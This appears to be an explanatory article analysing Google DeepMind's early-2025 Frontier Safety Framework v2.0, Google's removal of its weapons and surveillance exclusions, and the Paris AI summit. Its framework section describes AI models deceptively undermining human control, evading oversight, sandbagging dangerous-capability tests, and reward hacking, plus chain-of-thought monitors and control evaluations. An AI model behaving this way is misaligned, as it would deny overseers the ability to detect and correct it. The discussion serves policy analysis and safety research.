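# Google DeepMind from January to March 2025: the second Frontier Safety Framework, the end of the weapons pledge, and Gemini 2.5 Pro

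## What Google DeepMind had promised before 2025

Google DeepMind is the division of Google that builds the Gemini family of AI models. Between January and March 2025, it issued a new version of its rules for dangerous AI capabilities, and Google dropped a 2018 promise to keep its AI out of weapons. In late March, Google released its strongest model up to then, Gemini 2.5 Pro, without a published safety report. Critics of the last two steps accused Google of breaking its word. Whether they were right depends on exactly what Google and DeepMind had promised in at least six documents over a decade.

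### The laboratory and some basic terms

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 for between $400 million and $650 million, according to press reports. For years, the laboratory kept considerable independence from Google's headquarters in California. Its leaders tried to win more in 2021 but failed, TIME reported, and in 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, the company's other AI research team, to form Google DeepMind. Hassabis was chief executive throughout. In August 2026 he became chairman, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously chief technology officer, took charge of the division, Axios reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*.

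A trained AI model consists of *weights*, the numbers (usually billions of them) that training has adjusted. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and retrain it to remove its safeguards, so companies guard them against theft. Some developers release *open-weight models*, whose weights anyone can download. The developer can't recall such a model or see what people do with it. A *model card*, which some companies call a system card, is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, its limits and the results of safety tests.

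One of those tests, the *dangerous-capability test*, measures whether a model could help someone do severe harm if no safeguards were in place. Testers may ask the model questions written by biologists and compare its answers with those of experts, or they may give novices a task and measure how much better they do with the model's help. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' safety rules by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research as the most common subjects. Most of the companies set thresholds in advance and promise to strengthen their protections when test results approach them. This works only if the tests reveal everything the model can do, and METR found that seven of the twelve documents state an intention to ensure this.

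### Weapons and surveillance

The oldest promise dates from DeepMind's sale to Google. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (2026), the former Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner quotes Hassabis on a condition in the acquisition agreement: "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes". TIME described the forbidden uses as military and surveillance work. When Perrigo asked Hassabis about the contract in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (2025), Hassabis did not dispute that it had existed. None of these writers quotes the agreement, so it is hard to know what exceptions it had or whether it was meant to outlast a reorganisation. DeepMind's leaders had also hoped that an independent ethics board would govern the uses of their technology. According to TIME, the board met once, and a Google-wide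 policy soon replaced it.

That policy grew out of a staff revolt at Google. The company had a contract with the US Department of Defense under Project Maven, for which it developed AI to analyse drone footage. In April 2018 thousands of employees signed a petition asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work, and dozens resigned the following month, as Kelleher (2018) recounted in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. Google decided not to renew the contract. On 7 June Pichai published the AI Principles, seven objectives for the company's use of AI followed by four kinds of application that Google would not "design or deploy":

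1. "Technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm". Where there was a material risk of harm, Google would go ahead "only where we believe that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks", and with safety constraints.
2. Weapons, together with any other technology if its "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people".
3. Tools that "gather or use information for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms".
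4. Any technology "whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

Directly below the list, Pichai wrote that Google was not developing AI for use in weapons, but "we will continue our work with governments and the military in many other areas". His examples were cybersecurity, training, recruitment, healthcare for veterans, and search and rescue. The Principles therefore never banned military customers, and on this point they were much weaker than the 2014 condition as Hassabis describes it.

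The exclusions also left a lot to Google's judgement. The first required weighing costs against benefits, and Google would decide the balance. Kelleher pointed out that it was unclear which weapons have injury as their "principal purpose", and that Pichai had not specified the international norms on surveillance. Pichai called the Principles "concrete standards" that would govern research and business decisions, but he did not explain how anyone would hold Google to them, as CBS News noted in *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*. He also said Google was willing to adapt its approach over time. A later copy of Google's *AI Principles*, in circulation by May 2024, adds the line "this list may evolve" under the exclusions, which warned readers that the list could change but gave them little reason to expect that the weapons clause would be removed entirely.

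DeepMind made a separate promise six weeks after Pichai's, in the *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology. Signatories promise to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. More than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed when the Future of Life Institute (2018) announced the pledge on 18 July. The list of organisations includes Google DeepMind but not Google. Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman signed as individuals, as did Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research.

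The pledge covers a much smaller class of weapons than the AI Principles did. Within that class it is stricter, because the signatories also promised not to "support" the use of such weapons by others, and it has no clause for weighing benefits or revising the terms. It has no enforcement mechanism and relies on the signatories' reputations. It is the only weapons promise described here that Google could not change on its own.

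By 2024 the gap between making weapons and selling to militaries had become a dispute inside the laboratory. In a letter dated 16 May of that year, which TIME obtained, nearly 200 Google DeepMind employees, about 5% of the staff, asked the company to end its contracts with military organisations. They linked to TIME's earlier report that Google was supplying cloud computing and AI services directly to Israel's defence ministry under Project Nimbus, a wider contract with the Israeli government. They stressed that the letter was "not about the geopolitics of any particular conflict". Their argument was that *any* involvement with the military or with weapons manufacturing went against the AI Principles and damaged the laboratory's standing. They wanted the leadership to do three things:

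- investigate claims that militaries and arms makers were using Google Cloud
- cut off military users' access to DeepMind technology
- set up a new body to keep such users out in future

Google replied that it complied with the Principles. A spokesperson told TIME that Nimbus was for ordinary government workloads on a commercial cloud and was not meant for "highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence services". At a staff meeting in June, Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, said that the laboratory would not design or deploy AI for weaponry or mass surveillance, and that cloud customers had to follow the terms of service. Four people familiar with the matter told TIME that Google had met none of the letter's demands after three months.

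Google's argument was stronger on the wording alone. The Principles forbade designing or deploying AI for weapons but expressly allowed other work with armed forces, so selling general-purpose cloud services was not in itself a breach. The employees had a stronger case about how customers used those services. Several Google workers had told TIME that, for privacy reasons, the company could see little of how governments used its infrastructure. If so, Google could not easily check whether a customer was breaking the terms on which Ibrahim's assurance relied. Selling DeepMind's technology to any military was also already a reversal of the 2014 condition, well before Google changed the Principles.

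### Testing and disclosure

The second group of promises concerns what a company tells the public about a new model. In July 2023 Google and several other AI developers agreed to eight voluntary commitments, which the Biden White House published as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies agreed to have their own staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (*red-teaming*), with attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyberattacks, and a model's ability to copy itself. They also agreed to protect unreleased model weights as core intellectual property and to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope".

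Each report should include the safety evaluations, with dangerous-capability results as far as they can responsibly be disclosed. It should also cover limitations that affect how people should use the model, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of the adversarial testing that informed the decision to release it.

The scope clause is narrower than summaries of the commitments often suggest. Commitments that mention particular models cover only generative models "that are overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the examples of that frontier include OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Google's own PaLM 2. "Current" can be read in two ways. If it means July 2023, nearly every flagship model since then is covered, because nearly all of them beat GPT-4. If it means the time of each model's release, a company has promised a report only when its new model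 is better overall than everything already on the market, and a model that only matches a competitor's is exempt. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) takes the first reading, describing the pledge as covering major releases that surpass the state of the art at the time of the White House meeting.

The promises are even vaguer about timing, with no deadline for publishing a report after a release. The preamble describes a duty to make sure products are safe "before introducing them to the public", and counts publishing the assessments as part of that duty, so the natural reading is that the report comes with the model or very soon after. But a company could argue for publishing later, especially as the text doesn't define "significant" or "public release". The companies intended the promises to last until regulation covering substantially the same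 issues came into force.

Google repeated the disclosure promise in October 2023, when it agreed to follow a voluntary code of conduct from the G7 group of large democracies. Under the code, as Nolan and Kahn quote it, companies "publicly report advanced AI systems' capabilities, limitations and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use".

The third occasion was the AI summit in Seoul. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including Google, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. This time there was a deadline. According to AGORA's archive copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks by the upcoming AI Summit in France". That summit was to be in Paris in February 2025. Google DeepMind had already published version 1.0 of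 its Frontier Safety Framework earlier in May 2024.

The companies also agreed that each framework should set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless reduced, explain how the company chose them, and say what it would do if a model reached one. They committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold. That is the strongest promise in any of these documents, although each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them.

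The Seoul text's disclosure commitments cover more models than the White House text's. It defines frontier AI as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so a model that only matches the most advanced ones counts too. The signatories reaffirmed that they would publicly report capabilities and limitations, and agreed to explain what part, if any, governments and other outsiders play in assessing risks. However, a company may withhold details of how it carries out the commitments if publishing them would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". It should still share those details with trusted parties such as its home government, which for Google is the US government.

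### January 2025

That government left office on 20 January 2025, and Donald Trump rescinded Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI the same day. Among other things, the order had required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. Three days later Trump signed an order telling officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and undo anything that hindered American dominance in AI. Neither step cancelled the 2023 commitments, which were the companies' own promises and not part of Biden's order. But the new administration had not asked for them and had shown no interest in enforcing them.

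Also on 20 January, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem in many intermediate steps before it answers. On mathematics and programming tests it came close to o1, OpenAI's leading model of the same kind, and anyone could download it for free. A week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, as investors wondered whether American companies' spending on computing power had given them much of a lead.

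Google's current models belonged to the Gemini 2.0 family. Google had introduced the first, Gemini 2.0 Flash, in December 2024 as an "experimental" release. People outside the company could already use it, but it had not yet reached *general availability*, Google's term for a release for production use without significant restrictions. The Paris summit was due to open on 10 February.

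## 4 February 2025: version 2 of the Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) sets rules for detecting when a model has become able to help cause a catastrophe and for deciding how to respond. Version 1.0, from May 2024, was a pilot that the company aimed to put into practice by early 2025. Version 2.0 came out on 4 February, six days before the Paris summit, where the frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul were due. The announcement, Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), reported that staff were already applying the rules to models such as Gemini 2.0.

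The framework is built around *Critical Capability Levels* (CCLs), the levels of ability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigations. To set them, the company identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then determines the minimum abilities a model would need to do so. Version 2.0 has seven CCLs. Five concern misuse, in which people do harm with a model they access through Google's products or with a stolen copy. The other two concern models that themselves undermine human control.

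### From a warning to a release

Suppose Google trains a new Gemini model that might be good enough at laboratory science to help someone build a weapon. The relevant CCL is "CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) uplift 1". A model reaches it by giving significant help with scientific procedures that have both peaceful and harmful uses, so that a person or group with few resources becomes substantially more able to cause mass casualties than they would be without generative AI.

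Google first runs an *early warning evaluation*, a dangerous-capability test meant to show when a model is nearing the CCL. Testers equip the model with scaffolding (software and tools that let it do more than answer questions) because people will probably build such systems around it later. Google sets an *alert threshold* for each evaluation to flag any model that might reach the CCL before the next round of tests. The framework doesn't specify the thresholds or name the tests.

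A model that reaches the threshold may still be some way short of the CCL, so Google assesses how close it is, with outside experts "as needed", and draws up a response plan. An internal body, such as Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, or the Google Trust & Compliance Council, reviews and approves the plan. If the model is far from the CCL, the plan may involve only more testing. Otherwise the plan will usually combine security against theft of the weights with safeguards on the product, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and watching for misuse.

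If Google concludes that the model has reached the CCL, its staff must also write a *safety case*, an argument that they have reduced the severe risks to an appropriate level. For CBRN uplift 1, they might argue that the model refuses almost all harmful requests, that skilled testers rarely got round the safeguards, and that monitoring would catch most of the remaining attempts. They develop the safeguards and the argument together, considering how likely misuse is and how bad its consequences would be. A governance body must then judge the safety case adequate before the model can become generally available. After release, staff update the safety case using red-teaming and new threat analysis, and may also change the safeguards.

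The approval step is the firmest rule in the document, which elsewhere mostly describes what Google intends, recommends or may do. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the monitoring site AI Lab Watch, described version 2.0 on its release as "not very commitment-y", with a possible exception for the deployment safeguards. But the rule applies only to general availability, so Google could release an "experimental" model to the public without an approved safety case, and it gave Gemini 2.5 Pro that label in March. Google also decides what counts as an appropriate level of risk, and the framework contains no number or worked example.

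The whole procedure depends on the first test working. Collman, Rogero and Brewer (2025) make this objection to five companies' frameworks, including version 2.0, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superintelligent AI built with current methods to end in disaster. They point out that a test shows only the least a model can do. Users may later draw out more ability by retraining the model, and a sufficiently capable model might deliberately underperform. They want companies to estimate the chance that they have missed a dangerous ability, and the total risk that remains after all safeguards, even if the first estimates are guesses. Google's scaffolding and early thresholds partly meet the objection. But if the tests miss an ability altogether, none of the later steps happens, and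 Google doesn't estimate how often the tests might fail in this way.

### The five misuse levels

For each misuse CCL, Google recommends a level of protection for the weights, using a five-step scale from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Roughly, security level 2 (SL2) should stop opportunistic attacks by professionals, SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders, and SL4 the routine operations of leading state hackers. Google adopts RAND's principles for each level but not its list of concrete measures.

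| CCL | What the model can do | Recommended level | Google's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift 1 | Significantly help a low-resourced actor towards a mass-casualty attack | SL2 | A leak could be highly damaging, but low-resourced actors are unlikely to be much of a threat to the weights |
| Cyber autonomy 1 | Drastically cut the cost of complete attacks on poorly defended organisations, for example by automating them | SL2 | Theft could allow attacks at scale, but defences may improve too, and higher security would slow innovation |
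| Cyber uplift 1 | Cut the resources needed for high-impact attacks at least tenfold, compared with 2024 AI tools | SL2 | Fairly well-resourced attackers could hit critical targets more often, with the same uncertainty about defence |
| Machine learning R&D uplift 1 | Substantially speed up AI progress, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | SL3 | A thief could go on to build more powerful models, with lasting effects on society's ability to govern AI |
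| Machine learning R&D autonomy 1 | Fully automate AI research and development at a cost competitive with people using AI tools | SL4 | Anyone with enough computing power could soon reach far more dangerous abilities, perhaps with no effective defence |

Google said the update set out "stronger security protocols". This is fair for the two CCLs on AI research, but Stein-Perlman thought the recommended security levels low, and a comparison with version 1.0 supports him on the other three. Version 1.0 had its own security scale, and the first step above ordinary industry practice corresponded to roughly level 3 on an earlier RAND scale, which is close to SL3. For weapons and cyberattacks, Google now chose SL2, which is below that step. This didn't formally lower a requirement, because version 1.0 never said which CCL needed which step.

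The reason given for CBRN is also incomplete. A group too poor to steal the weights could still use them if a more capable thief published or sold them. Google says its security may often exceed the recommended minimum. That may well be true of a company its size, but outsiders can't check it from the framework.

Google may also lower a recommended level in some cases, for example if the model is not meaningfully more capable than widely available models that have not demonstrably contributed to severe risks, or if Google judges that the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks. The second exception is hard to reconcile with the reason for guarding weights, since an open release lets anyone remove the safeguards. For a model at a CCL, Google would presumably still need an approved safety case, which should be very hard to write for safeguards that anyone who downloads the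 model can remove. The framework has no procedure for weighing the benefits against the risks.

### Models that might undermine human control

Version 1.0 listed "misaligned AI" as a subject for future work. Version 2.0 has a section on *deceptive alignment*, by which Google means the risk that AI systems deliberately undermine human control. Google takes no position on how likely this is. The section's two CCLs concern *instrumental reasoning*, the ability to work out what steps would serve a goal.

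At level 1, a model understands its situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, Google can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. For high-stakes deployments, Google proposes an automated monitor that reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, for signs that it is using these abilities illicitly. At level 2, monitoring the model's output is no longer enough to detect or rule out the danger. Google proposes no safeguard for this level and describes finding one as a matter of active research.

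Developers would again write safety cases. Below level 1, they can argue that the model isn't capable of substantially undermining control. Above it, they have to argue that the monitor would catch a model that tried to undermine control, and support this with a *control evaluation*, a red-teaming exercise that tests the safeguards on the assumption that the model is trying. A model reaches level 2, by definition, when the monitor can no longer pass. This is a sensible definition because nobody has to know the model's goals to apply it. But Google doesn't promise to stop at level 2 if the research has produced nothing by then.

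In January, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind described MONA, a training method meant to prevent *reward hacking* over several steps, in which a model learns a plan that scores well in a way its designers didn't intend. MONA rewards each step according to how promising an overseer thinks it is, and ignores the step's later results. In three small test settings, it prevented hacks that ordinary training produced, even when the overseer couldn't detect them. In March, Google DeepMind's safety researchers reported that sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into more readable parts, were worse than a simpler technique at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

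### What changed from version 1.0

The biggest improvement was to tie security levels and deployment safeguards to particular CCLs. Version 1.0 described several grades of each but did not link them to CCLs. *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious*, a critical post of the time, pointed out this gap. In version 2.0, every misuse CCL has a recommended security level and requires a safety case. Google took the safety case procedure from the third of version 1.0's four grades of deployment safeguard, so a model that might have needed only the second grade before now gets a fuller review.

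Version 2.0 dropped some of the detail. The old grade required Google to set a target for how well its safeguards should hold up, aimed at keeping incidents below a number fixed in advance, and to have a red team confirm before release that the safeguards met it. It also called for some protection against misuse by Google's own staff, such as monitoring large internal deployments. The misuse procedure in version 2.0 has no such target, mentions red-teaming only as a step after release, and leaves out internal use.

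Google also dropped its fixed testing intervals without explaining why. Under version 1.0, it aimed to test models at every sixfold rise in *effective compute* and after every three months of fine-tuning. Effective compute is a measure that combines computing power, the size of the model and its training data, and improvements in algorithms. Under version 2.0, Google intends to test its most powerful models "regularly", along with any that might show an exceptional jump in ability.

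The interval also let outsiders know roughly how early a warning should come. Version 1.0 defined an early warning evaluation as one that Google was confident a model would pass while still a sixfold rise in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, short of the CCL. Models can improve in ways that effective compute measures badly, and Google had only said that it was "aiming" for this interval. But outsiders can check whether a company has met a fixed interval, which they can't do if it only says it will test "regularly".

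Version 2.0 also dropped the separate domain for autonomy. Its CCL described a model that could acquire resources by itself and use them to run and sustain copies of itself on rented hardware. Google explains in a footnote that the deceptive alignment section now covers most of the advanced risk, and that for misuse, SL2 would be adequate and no heightened deployment safeguards would be necessary. However, the two sections measure different things, since a criminal could use a self-copying model without the model deceiving anybody. The CCL for helping experts develop *new* biological threats also has no direct successor, because CBRN uplift 1 is about actors with few resources.

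The most important change in wording concerns what happens when safeguards aren't ready. In version 1.0, Google "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or else add protocols such as more precise tests. Either way, the stated purpose was that no model should reach a CCL without appropriate security or go into use at a CCL without appropriate safeguards. In version 2.0, the response plan "may involve" a pause. Version 1.0 was never an unconditional promise to stop, but it did commit Google to an outcome. Version 2.0 no longer includes that commitment, which makes it weaker than Google's Seoul promise to hold back any model it couldn't make safe enough.

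### A condition about other companies

Version 2.0 also has an escape clause that version 1.0 lacked. Google recommends some of its safeguards to the whole industry, but adds that its own adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

Google DeepMind defends its approach to security by arguing that security is a collective-action problem, in which one company's precautions do society much less good if others don't take them. For example, if three companies have models that can automate AI research and one guards its weights badly, thieves will target that company, and the public will benefit little from what the other two spent on security. Strong security also slows research, so a company that adopts it alone may fall behind.

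This is a good argument for common standards, but a weaker one for making your own precautions conditional. When a dangerous ability first appears, probably only one or two companies have it, so each company's security matters a great deal. The argument is strongest for precautions against theft. Google's filters reduce misuse of its own products whatever its rivals do, though they achieve less if a rival sells the same ability without filters. Yet the clause covers all the protocols in the framework, including the tests, which Google would need just to know what it had built.

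The condition was also unlikely to be met. In December 2025 METR still counted only twelve companies with published frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six companies that signed the Seoul commitments but published no framework, among them Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, and notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed. On a strict reading, Google could have invoked the clause at any time. The Seoul commitments had no exception for what competitors were doing.

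Stelling and colleagues found that several companies, not only Google, measure risk against their competitors or make their safeguards depend on what competitors do. They warn that if one company lowers its standards, the baseline for the others falls too. They also report the reply from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. That is a real drawback, but a company whose commitments carry a condition like Google's can't offer the public much assurance.

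The framework's disclosure clause is similarly cautious. If Google judges that a model has both reached a CCL and poses an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety, it "aims" to share information with the appropriate government authorities where that would help the development of safe AI. It may also consider telling other organisations. The clause does not require Google to publish test results, so any duty to release a safety report with a new model had to come from Google's other promises.

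### Outside grades and later versions

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published on 17 July, has the clearest dated grade for version 2.0. The institute gathered evidence on seven companies between 24 March and 24 June, when version 2.0 was in force, and six outside experts graded them in six areas. To grade the safety frameworks, the experts used an analysis by SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management. Google DeepMind got a D+ in this area, as did Meta and xAI, while Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C. Google DeepMind's overall grade was C-.

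Google has since revised the framework twice, publishing version 3.0 on 22 September 2025 and version 3.1 on 17 April 2026.

| Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved safety case before general availability | Before any external deployment | Same, though Google may skip the capability assessment for small, low-risk releases |
| SL2 for CBRN and cyber | Same | "Security Level 2+", with added measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups |
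| Testing "regularly" | Risk assessment for a model's first external deployment, and again after material gains in ability | Same approach in more detail |
| A pause "may" be part of the response plan | No such sentence | No such sentence |
| Adoption "may depend" on other developers | Condition gone, but rivals' safeguards count in judging Google's own | Same |
| Open release can justify lower security | Same | Same |
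| Three councils named | "Appropriate governance function" | Short governance section that names no bodies |
| Two instrumental reasoning levels | Both kept, but as "illustrative only" | Level 1 becomes a lower-tier threshold with periodic risk assessments; level 2 gone |

The first row is the most useful correction, because a public release labelled "experimental" is no longer exempt from the safety-case rule. Neither later version restored the autonomy domain or the sixfold interval. Version 3.0 added a CCL for harmful manipulation and merged the two cyber levels. It also removed the numbers from the thresholds, so "2x" progress in AI research became progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

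Version 3.0 largely moved the condition about competitors rather than removing it. Version 2.0 already let Google relax security when comparable models were widely available. Under version 3.0, Google can also cite a rival's weaker safeguards as a reason to release its own model, on the grounds that the release adds little risk. Stelling and colleagues list this among five changes from version 2.0 that lowered the company's marks, along with the vaguer thresholds and the loss of the named councils.

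They gave version 3.0 an overall score of 20%. The median for the twelve companies was 18%, and Anthropic scored highest with 34%. The scale is demanding, with 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company that combined the best practice of all twelve would reach only 51%. The score covers what a company has written down, not what it does, and firm promises score higher than discretionary ones. The team comes from SaferAI, which also supplied the analysis behind the D+, so the two results are not independent.

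Version 3.1 reversed some of the decline. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a researcher at the governance institute GovAI called it a meaningful improvement, mainly for the stronger security and the new lower-tier thresholds, which prompt action before a risk becomes severe. The researcher also found the governance section thin because it doesn't specify who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

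## February 2025: the weapons pledge is dropped, and the Paris summit

On the day Google DeepMind published version 2.0 of the framework, Google rewrote its company-wide AI Principles and deleted the section headed "Applications we will not pursue". This removed all four of the 2018 exclusions, including those on weapons and surveillance.

The Washington Post was first to spot the change, according to Quartz. In *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, Tiku and De Vynck used an Internet Archive copy to show that the list was still on Google's site the previous Thursday. A Google spokesperson declined to answer their specific questions about weapons and surveillance, and referred them to a post published that day by Hassabis and James Manyika, Google's senior vice president for technology and society.

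That post, Google's *Responsible AI*, covers a yearly progress report and the new Frontier Safety Framework before announcing an update to the Principles. It doesn't mention that Google had removed anything, so readers who didn't know the 2018 list could not tell from it that the weapons promise was gone. Google left Pichai's 2018 post online with a note at the top pointing to the new version.

### What replaced the exclusions

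The new Google document has three tenets: "bold innovation", "responsible development and deployment", and "collaborative progress, together". Under the first, Google will develop and deploy AI where the likely overall benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". Under the second, it promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align its work with users' goals, social responsibility, and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. The third, which covers building tools for others and working with researchers and governments, contains no restrictions.

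Manyika and Hassabis also wrote in their post that Google would consider whether a project needed "bespoke research and development" or relied on general-purpose technology that was already widely available. They didn't explain how this would affect a decision, but Google would presumably approve projects using general-purpose technology more readily, since a customer it refused could get something similar elsewhere. But the uses of a general-purpose model are much harder for Google to predict than those of a system it builds for one customer.

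### Google's defence

Manyika and Hassabis gave two main reasons for the update. The first was that AI had grown from a niche research topic into something almost as widespread as mobile phones, and bodies such as the G7 had published common standards for it. The second was a "global competition taking place for AI leadership", which they thought democracies should win. They argued that companies and governments with democratic values should therefore work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

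Hassabis expanded on this in Paris the following week, in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI*. He argued that only a few companies had such technology eight or ten years earlier, whereas there were now "tons of models available", Chinese and Western, open and proprietary. He said that "Western democratic values are under threat" and that Google was "duty bound" to help where it was "uniquely suited" to do so, for example in defending against cyberattacks and biological attacks carried out with AI. He still thought nobody should have lethal autonomous weapons, though he noted that some countries were building them. He said of the Principles, "Our values and our intent has not changed."

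Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, told a staff meeting on 12 February that much had changed since 2018 and that it would be good for society if Google took part in the ongoing geopolitical discussions.

Tiku and De Vynck called Google an outlier among leading AI developers for having such restrictions. OpenAI had agreed in late 2024 to develop technology for the Pentagon with the arms maker Anduril, and Anthropic had partnered with the defence contractor Palantir to supply Claude models to US intelligence and defence agencies. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who had worked on emerging technologies at the Pentagon, told Tiku and De Vynck that it made sense for Google to update its policy "to reflect the new reality".

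These are good reasons for a technology company to work with democratic armed forces, but the 2018 Principles already allowed that. Cybersecurity, half of Hassabis's example, was on Pichai's list of permitted military work. A better argument for dropping the weapons clause would have been that it also ruled out defensive weapons, such as systems that shoot down missiles, but this argument appears in neither the post nor the Axios interview. Google also does not explain why competition with autocracies requires it to drop its promise against surveillance that violates international norms. Hassabis's two points are also in tension, because the more commoditised AI models are, the less often Google will be uniquely able to help.

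### The critics

Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* criticises the new text for promising to "align with" human rights without explaining how, and argues that the episode shows why voluntary guidelines can't replace law. It acknowledges that nobody outside Google knew how far the company had followed the old Principles, but says employees had at least been able to cite them when they objected to a project. EPIC, a privacy group in Washington, objects to "imprecise commitments" in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) and notes that the change came shortly after Trump overturned Biden's order on AI safety. Amnesty International's *Google's shameful decision to reverse its ban on AI for weapons* (2025) raises the concern that Google could now sell products that power mass surveillance and drone strikes.

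Former employees also criticized the change. Lilly Irani, now a professor at the University of California, San Diego, told Tiku and De Vynck that the 2018 text had also promised to respect international law, and that the US government had routinely broken those limits. She took the change as a reminder of "the emptiness of Google's promises". If she is right, the removal mattered less than the other critics thought. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, said in April 2025 that he was "very disappointed". He speculated, with no inside information, that Google feared the Trump administration would treat it badly if it refused to make weapons.

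On 19 February three Democratic senators, Edward Markey, Jeff Merkley and Peter Welch, wrote to Pichai. In the letter, published by the Office of Senator Markey (2025), they noted that the post by Manyika and Hassabis "made no reference" to the removal. They posed seven questions for Google to answer by 7 March. Among other things, they asked why Google had removed the limits and how it would put "appropriate human oversight" into practice. They also asked whether it was developing or had deployed surveillance tools that violated international norms, or anything that could be considered a weapon. They wanted Google to commit to consulting workers, experts and affected communities before developing any AI that conflicted with the 2018 text. The letter had no legal force, and the senators' party was in the minority. It is unclear whether Google replied.

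### Had anything changed?

Outsiders can't check whether Google's values and intentions stayed the same, but they can compare the two texts to test the stronger claim Hassabis made to Perrigo in April, that "nothing's changed about our principles."

| Subject | 2018 Principles | 2025 Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits and risks | Go ahead where likely benefits substantially exceed foreseeable risks | Almost the same wording |
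| Weapons | Will not design or deploy them | Not mentioned |
| Surveillance | Will not design or deploy tools for surveillance that violates international norms | Not mentioned |
| International law and human rights | Will not design or deploy technology whose purpose contravenes them | Oversight and due diligence to "align with" them |
| Harmful uses by others | "We will work to limit potentially harmful or abusive applications" | Safeguards to "mitigate unintended or harmful outcomes" |
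| General-purpose or custom technology | One of four factors in judging likely uses | Not in the Principles, but in the accompanying post |

Hassabis told Perrigo that the fundamental thing had always been that the benefits should substantially outweigh the harm. The 2018 principles did include this test, as well as the distinction between general-purpose and custom technology. But the test applied only to work that the exclusions had not already ruled out, and they ruled out designing weapons however large Google thought the benefits were. Since February 2025 Google can design a weapon if its own committees think the benefits are large enough, so the claim that nothing had changed is false.

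Turner makes a more general objection in his longer essay, *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026). He thinks a principle has to be a commitment made beforehand that its holder can't argue away when it becomes inconvenient, so a promise to weigh costs and benefits case by case doesn't qualify. Hassabis's answer to this comes from a discussion with his biographer about his failed attempt to negotiate a safety charter for DeepMind. He doubted that anyone could write bright-line rules years ahead, because "you'll probably draw the lines in the wrong places". This worry is reasonable for a technology that changes every few months, but weaker for weapons and surveillance, where the 2018 lines were about purposes, which change much more slowly.

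### The Paris summit

The AI Action Summit opened on 10 February. Britain had hosted the first summit in the series in 2023 to discuss the dangers of advanced AI, but the French hosts put much more weight on investment and adoption. In *The AI Action Summit* (2025), the published transcript of his speech, Pichai predicted a "golden age of innovation" and told the leaders, "The biggest risk could be missing out." He said Google expected to invest about $75 billion in capital expenditure that year. He wanted governments to rely on existing laws and fill the gaps, to keep their rules consistent across borders, and to adopt AI themselves.

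Pichai mentioned risks including inaccurate answers, deepfakes, energy use and effects on jobs. He did not mention the kind of severe risks the Frontier Safety Framework covers, or the framework itself, although Google had promised to publish such a framework by this summit.

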